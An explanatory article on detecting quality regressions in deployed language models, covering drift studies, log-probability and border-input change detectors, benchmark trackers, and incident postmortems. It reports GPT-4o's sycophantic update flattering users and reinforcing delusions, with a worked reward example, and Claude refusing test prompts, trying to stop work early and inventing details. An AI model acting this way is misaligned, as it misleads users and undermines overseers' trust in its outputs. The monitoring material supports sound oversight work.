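*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported.

All 500 numbers in the test were prime, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. When they tested the models on 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime", while the June version almost always answered "composite". This switch looks like a collapse in ability on a test made up only of primes. They argued that the paper showed a change in behaviour, which providers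 often alter through fine-tuning, but was not evidence of a loss of capability.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own. On the enlarged set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, close to chance, and the June version classified 98.7% of the numbers as composite. The June result fits the objection, but the March score doesn't, because a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 50%. The choice of composites probably explains the higher March score. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, whereas more than 80% of the composites in the range that Chen and colleagues sampled are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could apparently identify many of these easy cases.

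Much of the drop came from how the June version answered. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the average response shrank from 638 characters in March to about four in June. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6% and the June version 51.0%.

For a company that builds on the model, a change in behaviour can do as much damage as a loss of ability. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written fell from 52% in March to 10% in June because the June version put formatting marks around the code. With the marks removed, the share rose from 52% to 70% over the same period. An agent built with LangChain answered 1.2% of questions correctly in March and 37.8% in June, partly because the March version had not used the format that the software expected.

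Chen and colleagues also used an opinion survey to test whether differences between versions exceeded the variation between repeated runs. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June, while two runs of the same version disagreed on 2.8% (March) or 7.0% (June), which rules out randomness as the main cause. But Kaplan points out that neither this study nor several similar later ones report how small a change they could have detected. OpenAI had also labelled the two versions separately, so the comparison isn't evidence of unannounced changes under one name.

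### Tracking log probabilities

Repeating a benchmark every day is expensive. One project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper check.

Before a language model writes a token (a word or part of a word), it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token in return, and repeat this several times in each of two periods. For every token that appears in the results, they average its log probability in the first period (a) and in the second (b). The test statistic is the mean absolute difference over all m tokens:

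S = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₘ − bₘ|) / m.

If one token's average moves from −0.5 to −0.8 and another's from −1.2 to −1.0, S is (0.3 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.25.

Log probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, because providers batch requests with other customers' requests and run them on different machines. A permutation test accounts for this by pooling the responses from both periods, repeatedly splitting them at random into two new groups, and recalculating S for each split. If only 1% of the random splits give an S as large as the S for the original two periods, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

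The method works even though the letter "x" has nothing to do with refunds, because fine-tuning or compressing a model typically alters all its weights, which shifts its probabilities on unrelated prompts too. To test it, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. They fine-tuned some on as few as one example, and deleted weights from others or added random noise. They then compared three methods. The costs are calculated for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

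| Method | Evidence compared | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra test | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text of 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the first two methods overlap widely (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944), so log-probability tracking may not be more accurate than the algebra test overall, but it is clearly cheaper.

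Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Models with published weights accounted for 34 of the changes, but they also made up most of the endpoints. The 19 OpenAI endpoints had no suspected changes.

These are suspected changes because no provider confirmed them. Of the four the researchers contacted, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those said it made changes regularly. Because the researchers had no confirmed changes to check against, they used a strict rule instead of relying on p-values. They compared successive 24-hour windows and counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities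 moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so the live monitoring probably missed many of the small changes the method can detect in the laboratory.

Log-probability tracking doesn't show what has changed or whether the change matters to users. On one endpoint, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which probably reflects a superficial change in how the provider converts tokens to text. A provider could also make long answers shorter without affecting the first token, and tracking that checks only the first token would miss this. For the refund agent, an alert would be a good reason to run the regression suite that day, but weak evidence that the agent had got worse.

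### Services that hide log probabilities

Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) presents B3IT, a method that needs only the text of the answer.

At temperature zero, a model should always choose the most probable next token. But for some prompts, two tokens are so nearly tied that rounding and batching determine which one the model picks, and repeated requests produce different answers. The researchers call such prompts border inputs. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, and then the same token appears every time.

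To find border inputs, they send short random prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one first token. If two tokens are exactly tied, all three answers agree with probability 2 × 0.5³ = 1/4, so the search finds about three quarters of such prompts. They then sample five border inputs 50 times each as a reference, and three times each at every later check. On an unchanged model, one tied prompt will give three identical answers in a quarter of checks, but all five will do so in only about one check in 1,000.

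B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.9 on altered versions of nine open models, at a cost of $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, run at temperature zero, reached 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT needs a border input, which the researchers could find for only 78% of 131 live endpoints. It also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, including the first token.

In a live test, daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. Together AI's own records directly confirm one of them. On 29 January, the company began redirecting requests for Mistral 7B to a different model with 14 billion parameters. A shop that had tested its agent on the smaller model would have been running it on an untested model from that day.

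OpenAI has returned a "system fingerprint" with some responses and advised developers to treat a new value as a sign that the system has changed, but a developer who followed this advice would have had constant alerts. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 fingerprints over two months, always with the same prompt and settings. Even the model names that include a date, which are supposed to identify a fixed version, each returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints.

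Many of those alerts would probably have been false. Log-probability tracking detected no change in one of the same dated models, GPT-4o from August 2024, between June and December 2025. The two studies cover different months, but together they suggest that the label varies with hardware or software details that have little effect on the answers.

### ChatGPT-5 under one name

Some model names are meant to refer to different versions over time. According to OpenAI's documentation, "gpt-5-chat-latest" refers to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested it in October 2025 with 14 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user with signs of mania or an interest in conspiracies. The researchers compared their results with the SpiralBench benchmark's August results for the same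 model name and the same 14 opening messages.

In August, harmful behaviour such as flattery and reinforcing delusions was about ten times as common and intense as helpful behaviour such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. In October, helpful behaviour dominated. The results for GPT-4o hardly changed between the two dates, so a difference in the simulated user or the judge is unlikely to explain the shift.

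The size of the reversal is less certain. GPT-5 graded both sets of conversations, and Kirgis and colleagues report that its grades showed a difference of the same order of magnitude in October as in August. But two research assistants who also graded the October conversations gave average scores of 5.05 for helpful behaviour and 1.95 for harmful behaviour, a ratio of only 2.6 to 1. No comparable human grades exist for August.

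The way a tester reaches the model can also affect its score. GPT-4o scored 12.70 for harmful behaviour through the API and 7.40 on the ChatGPT website. A monitor that uses only the API could therefore misrepresent what people on the website experience.

### Daily benchmark runs

Change detectors can't measure how well an agent does its job, so some outside groups run agents on the same benchmark every day. MarginLab does this for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using selected tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of software problems. According to FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, MarginLab began after Anthropic published an account of faults that had degraded Claude in 2025.

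MarginLab always uses the latest release of Claude Code, so the results reflect what users get, but a drop could come from either the model or the harness. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the tracker also records tokens, cost, running time and the number of tool calls. If the pass rate falls and tool calls jump, the agent may be repeating failed steps.

A single day's results are noisy. If an agent passes 58% of 50 independent trials, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, and the 95% interval extends about 14 points either way. Pooling several days of results narrows the interval. The table assumes the agent's normal pass rate is known exactly.

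| Period | Trials | 95% margin | Drop detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50 | 13.7 points | 20 points |
| 7 days | 350 | 5.2 points | 7 points |
| 30 days | 1,500 | 2.5 points | 4 points |

If the tracker repeats the same tasks, differences in their difficulty cancel out between periods, and the real margins are somewhat smaller.

Pooling helps detect a small decline that lasts, but it can hide a short one. If the pass rate falls by 10 points for three days, the weekly average drops by 4.3 points, which is within its margin of error, and the monthly average drops by one point. An average over those three days would reveal the drop about 70% of the time, but nobody knows in advance which days to choose. Testing each day separately at the 5% level would produce about 18 false alarms a year.

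A change-point test does not require choosing a period. The Page–Hinkley test adds up how far each result falls below the running average, minus a small allowance for noise, and raises an alarm when the total has grown by a set amount. Good results bring the total back down, so an isolated bad day has little effect, but a run of slightly bad days eventually triggers the alarm. AI Stupid Level (2026), another tracking site, uses this test on separate coding, reasoning and tool-use suites. As of 2 December 2026, it had detected no sustained decline in Claude Fable 5.1 on any suite.

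That site's combined score needs more careful interpretation because it can change when the model hasn't. If a suite is missing or out of date, the site leaves it out and gives the others more weight. For example, if three equally weighted suites score 95, 95 and 80, the average is 90. If the third suite fails to run, the average rises to 95.

Outside testers may also get a different model from the one they asked for. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 in 2026, because it refused some test prompts and the service passed others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A benchmark score under these conditions partly measures how often the service switches models. If the provider changed its switching rule, the score could change even though both models stayed the same.

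### Scoring real conversations

None of these monitors covers the refund agent's own tools, policy and customers. To cover them, the shop has to grade its own transcripts, which have no reference answers. An LLM judge can still check each reply against the policy and the tool results in the transcript, but the shop would have to check the payments database to see what happened to any refund that timed out.

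Kirgis and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade conversations without reference answers, although the conversations were simulated. For each kind of behaviour, GPT-5 had to quote every instance from the assistant's replies and rate the strength of each from 1 to 3. The quotations make the verdicts easier for a person to check.

Agreement depended heavily on the criterion. For suggestions to seek help, the judge's kappa with the two research assistants was 0.77 and 0.74, and the assistants' kappa with each other was 0.73. For harmful advice, the judge's kappa was 0.20 with each assistant, and the assistants' kappa with each other was only 0.13. The judge agreed with the assistants about as well as they agreed with each other, but on harmful advice that is a very low standard. The difference between the two criteria is another reason to word a judge's criteria narrowly.

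The choice of transcripts matters too. Complaints miss the false refund notices that customers believe, and a random sample contains few rare failures. If the refund tool fails in 100 of 10,000 weekly conversations, a random sample of 500 will include about five of them. The shop could instead grade all 100 and a random 400 of the other 9,900, and count each of the 400 as 24.75 conversations. If the judge flags 20 of the failures and four of the rest, the estimated share of flagged conversations is

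(20 + 4 × 24.75) / 10,000 = 1.2%.

This is still the judge's rate, and the shop needs human labels to correct it for the judge's errors.

### When customers' requests change

The error rate in real conversations can rise or fall even if the agent stays the same, because customers may start asking for different things. Suppose, as an invented example, that the refund agent makes more false claims about partial returns than about simple ones. The agent stays the same from March to April, then an update in May makes it worse at both kinds of return.

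| Month | Errors, simple returns | Errors, partial returns | Share of partial returns | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 2% | 10% | 10% | 2.8% |
| April | 2% | 10% | 30% | 4.4% |
| May | 3% | 15% | 5% | 3.6% |

There was no regression in April and no improvement in May, although the overall rate suggests both. The shop can correct for the changing mix of requests by applying March's mix to every month. April's rate is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%, the same as in March, and May's is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 15% = 4.2%.

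The categories have to describe something the agent can't influence, such as the customer's first message. Grouping conversations by whether a tool failed would be risky. If an update made the agent send malformed requests, more tools would fail, and the correction would treat the extra failures as a change in circumstances and hide part of the regression. Reweighting also can't correct for changes the categories don't record, such as partial returns becoming harder because they begin to involve several discounts.

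An A/B test that assigns customers to the two versions at random is more reliable. Each version then receives a similar mix of requests, including kinds that nobody thought to record. This works for the shop's own updates, but not when the provider changes the model without keeping the old one available.

In that case, the shop can compare its live error rate with the results on a fixed set of prompts, using the same version of the judge for both. If both get worse together, the likely cause is a change in the agent or the model. If only the live rate gets worse, the requests may have changed, or the agent may have got worse at something the fixed prompts don't cover. Rerunning the fixed prompts can't show which of these happened, so someone has to read the newly flagged conversations and turn some of them into tests.

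## Regressions that reached users

OpenAI and Anthropic test their models before release and monitor them afterwards, but regressions have reached their customers. The companies have described three such episodes in detail, including which tests they ran and why those tests missed the problem.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. A refund agent with this fault might agree with a customer who wrongly insists that the refund window is 60 days. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

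OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included more recent data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose flattery costs an answer 3 points on the main signal and earns it 2 points from user feedback. If the main signal has weight w and user feedback has weight 1 − w, flattery changes the total reward by

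2 × (1 − w) − 3 × w = 2 − 5w.

At w = 0.50 the result is −0.50, so training discourages flattery. Lowering w by 0.05, to 0.45, raises the result to −0.25, so training still discourages flattery. Three such changes lower w to 0.35 and raise the result to +0.25, so training rewards flattery.

OpenAI did test the combined model, but the results conflicted.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on fixed prompts | Generally good, including those for behaviour |
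| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI released the update because of users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. A larger A/B test wouldn't have helped, because users were in effect the graders, and flattery can raise their ratings.

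In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and left out the testers' doubts. The strength of those doubts is in dispute. In the second account, OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated the release for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

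The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises their findings. The team responsible for the model's tone had found the update too sycophantic and warned against it, but management approved it because users in the A/B test came back more often. If this is right, people had detected the regression before release, and the mistake was to overrule them. In both accounts, the testers noticed something the automated evaluations missed.

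OpenAI has since begun adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement. Before that, it had used its hallucination evaluations mainly to track progress. It also planned to offer volunteers an early trial and to announce even minor updates.

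### Anthropic's server faults of August and September 2025

Some regressions begin in the systems that run a model. In early August 2025, users started to complain about Claude's answers. Anthropic eventually found three overlapping faults, which it described in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

| Fault | Effect | Start | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | From 4 September |
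| Misconfigured servers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | 25 August | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | The most probable next token sometimes vanished from the options | Late August | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |

In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a problem related to the compiler bug. In August, its engineers fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed the deeper compiler bug it had been hiding. The same prompt could then succeed on one request and fail on the next, depending on factors such as whether debugging tools were running.

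The routing error at first affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Suppose an evaluation normally has a 90% pass rate and every affected answer fails. A tenth of the affected answers would have failed anyway, so the pass rate falls to 0.90 × 0.992 = 89.28%. By the usual sample-size formula, a team needs about 28,000 independent trials per version to detect this drop 80% of the time. If the error affected only answers that would otherwise have passed, the pass rate would fall to 89.2% and the team would need about 23,000 trials per version.

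| Requests affected | Share of otherwise good answers that the fault spoils | Pass rate | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | All | 89.28% | about 28,000 |
| 0.8% | Half | 89.64% | about 111,000 |
| 16% | All | 75.6% | about 100 |

The last row corresponds to the worst hour, on 31 August. Two days earlier, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing had sent more requests to the wrong servers. A modest test suite could have detected a fault that large, but only if it had sent its requests through the same production servers at the right time.

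The average also hid large differences between users. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some users had a much worse experience than others. This "sticky" routing would also complicate testing, because if a team sent 100 test prompts in one session, most would probably reach the same server and the results wouldn't be independent.

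Anthropic gives several reasons for the slow detection. Its evaluations were noisy and didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent that writes a syntax error can read the error message and fix the line. A grader that checks only the final program would miss the mistake, though the extra work might show up in the number of steps. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Complaints spiked on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to that day's routing change.

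A check for a specific rare fault can find it in far fewer trials than a comparison of pass rates. Suppose one reply in 10,000 contains stray Thai characters, and every such reply fails. Detecting the resulting fall in a 90% pass rate would take about 175 million trials per version. A program that searches for Thai characters in replies to English prompts would have a 95% chance of finding at least one case in 30,000 replies. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

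### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The following spring, users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful and careless. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced this to three changes to the product around the model. The API was unaffected, so an outside tracker that queried the model directly would not have detected the problem.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its tests had already shown that medium effort slightly reduced performance but greatly shortened delays. Anthropic considered this a fair trade, but many users disagreed. Most users kept the default, although they could choose a higher setting. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

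A bug followed on 26 March. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each request, so the model can see why it made its previous edits. To make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour's pause, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, but the software deleted all but the latest block on every later turn. If the refund agent had this bug and a customer came back after more than an hour, the agent might still have the order details but lose its reasons for refusing the refund.

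The bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried public builds. They took more than a week to find the cause, and Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

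A targeted test could simulate an hour's pause, send several messages and count the blocks of reasoning in each request. It wouldn't need an LLM judge or thousands of trials, but someone would have to think of testing a resumed session. Anthropic also had two models review the faulty code later. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 didn't. The result is promising, but reviewing code already known to be faulty doesn't show how many false alarms the models would raise on good code.

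On 16 April, Anthropic changed the system prompt to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and, for most tasks, final replies to 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April.

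Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how many tasks each contained. With enough evaluations, one of them could show a 3% drop by chance, though a similar drop in two models makes this less likely. The original suite may have lacked the kind of task that the limit harmed, or been too small to detect such a small drop.

Anthropic plans to have more staff use the exact public build. It also promised to run broad evaluations on each model for every system prompt change, test the effect of individual lines, and release changes gradually when they might reduce quality.

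### An audit from one user's logs

While Anthropic was still investigating, benvanik (2026) published *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files. According to *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), Ben Vanik analysed the data for a complaint that Stella Laurenzo filed on GitHub. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) identifies Laurenzo as a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD.

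The files recorded 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April. The most useful measure, the number of files Claude read per edit, fell from 6.6 in the period up to 12 February to 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. Over the same interval, the share of edits to files that Claude hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. These counts come from the tool log, so they don't depend on a judge.

| Week of | Files read per edit | Change to Claude Code |
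|---|---|---|
| 26 January (from 30 January) | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Lower default effort (4 March) |
| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Caching bug (26 March) |
| 30 March (to 1 April) | 1.6 | |

Most of the fall came before 4 March, so none of the three changes Anthropic named can explain it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) finds that the symptoms closely match all three causes, but the length limit came two weeks after the last log. Another possible cause is adaptive thinking, a feature Anthropic introduced in early February that lets the model decide how much to reason.

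The logs cover one user, Vanik, whose work also changed. Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time in February but five to ten or more in March, on a wider range of projects. Claude itself wrote the analysis, and some of its comparisons are unfair. For instance, a script that caught Claude trying to stop work early triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before. But Vanik chose the phrases the script looks for in response to particular incidents, so it was bound to find more cases in the period those incidents came from.

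Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that Anthropic had begun hiding the model's reasoning from users, not reducing it, so the analysis probably misread some of the data. This objection applies to Vanik's estimates of reasoning length but not to the counts of reads and edits.

On Hacker News, Cherny (posting as bcherny) also described hallucinated details in five transcripts from a user whose effort setting was already high. Claude had invented a version number for a payment API, part of a code identifier and a list of software packages, all on turns where it produced no reasoning. Turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns and suggested turning it off, but users who tried this disagreed about whether it helped. Five transcripts are weak evidence of a cause, especially since Cherny didn't say how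 often Claude was right without reasoning. Anthropic left this problem out of its later account of the complaints.

### Why users noticed first

In all three episodes, complaints from users led to the fix. The time this took varied widely.

| Change | Extent | Days until the fix or rollback began |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | ChatGPT users of the model | 4 |
| Routing error | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16% | 30 |
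| Lower default effort | Claude Code users who kept the default | 34 |
| Caching bug | Sessions resumed after an hour | 15 |
| Length limit | Claude Code users of three models | 4 |

A fault that affects everyone should be easier to notice, but these cases are too few to show that it is. Anthropic found the length limit's effect quickly because it was already investigating other complaints. The lower effort setting was also widespread, but it lasted longest because Anthropic had chosen it deliberately.

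Users can find regressions that tests miss, partly because they see many more answers. If a fault spoils 0.8% of a million answers, 8,000 bad answers reach people who may recognise them. Users also do things that test suites leave out, such as resuming yesterday's session. Suppose 2% of an agent's sessions resume after a long pause, and a bug cuts their success rate from 90% to 60%. The overall rate falls by only 0.6 points, which takes about 40,000 trials per version to detect. A separate group of tests for resumed sessions would need only about 30 trials per version.

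But users' complaints are also noisy. In both of its accounts, Anthropic writes that it could not at first distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. Feedback can also be contradictory, as when users preferred the sycophantic GPT-4o in a trial but complained about it after release. Specific examples are more useful than a count of complaints. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback on particular sessions or posted reproducible cases made the Claude Code fixes possible.

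### The limits of incident reports

Published incidents can't show how well release tests work, because companies rarely report the regressions they catch. Suppose one company makes 100 harmful changes and its tests stop 97 of them, while another makes three and its tests stop none. Both could publish three incident reports, despite catch rates of 97% and 0%. Published incidents also leave out faults that nobody noticed, which may be the subtlest ones.

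The companies also choose what to disclose. OpenAI's description of its testers' warnings differs from the one employees gave the New York Times. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models, but some users suspect that it was saving computing power, and outsiders can't settle the question without internal records. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

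Estimates of the damage are just as hard to compare. Nolan also cites Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, who said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Kennedy's figure combines defects, security problems and task completion, while Anthropic's 3% refers to a single prompt change on a single evaluation.

A company could check what its release tests detect by planting faults of known size. For example, it could send 0.8% of test requests to a misconfigured server or delete an agent's earlier reasoning after a simulated pause.
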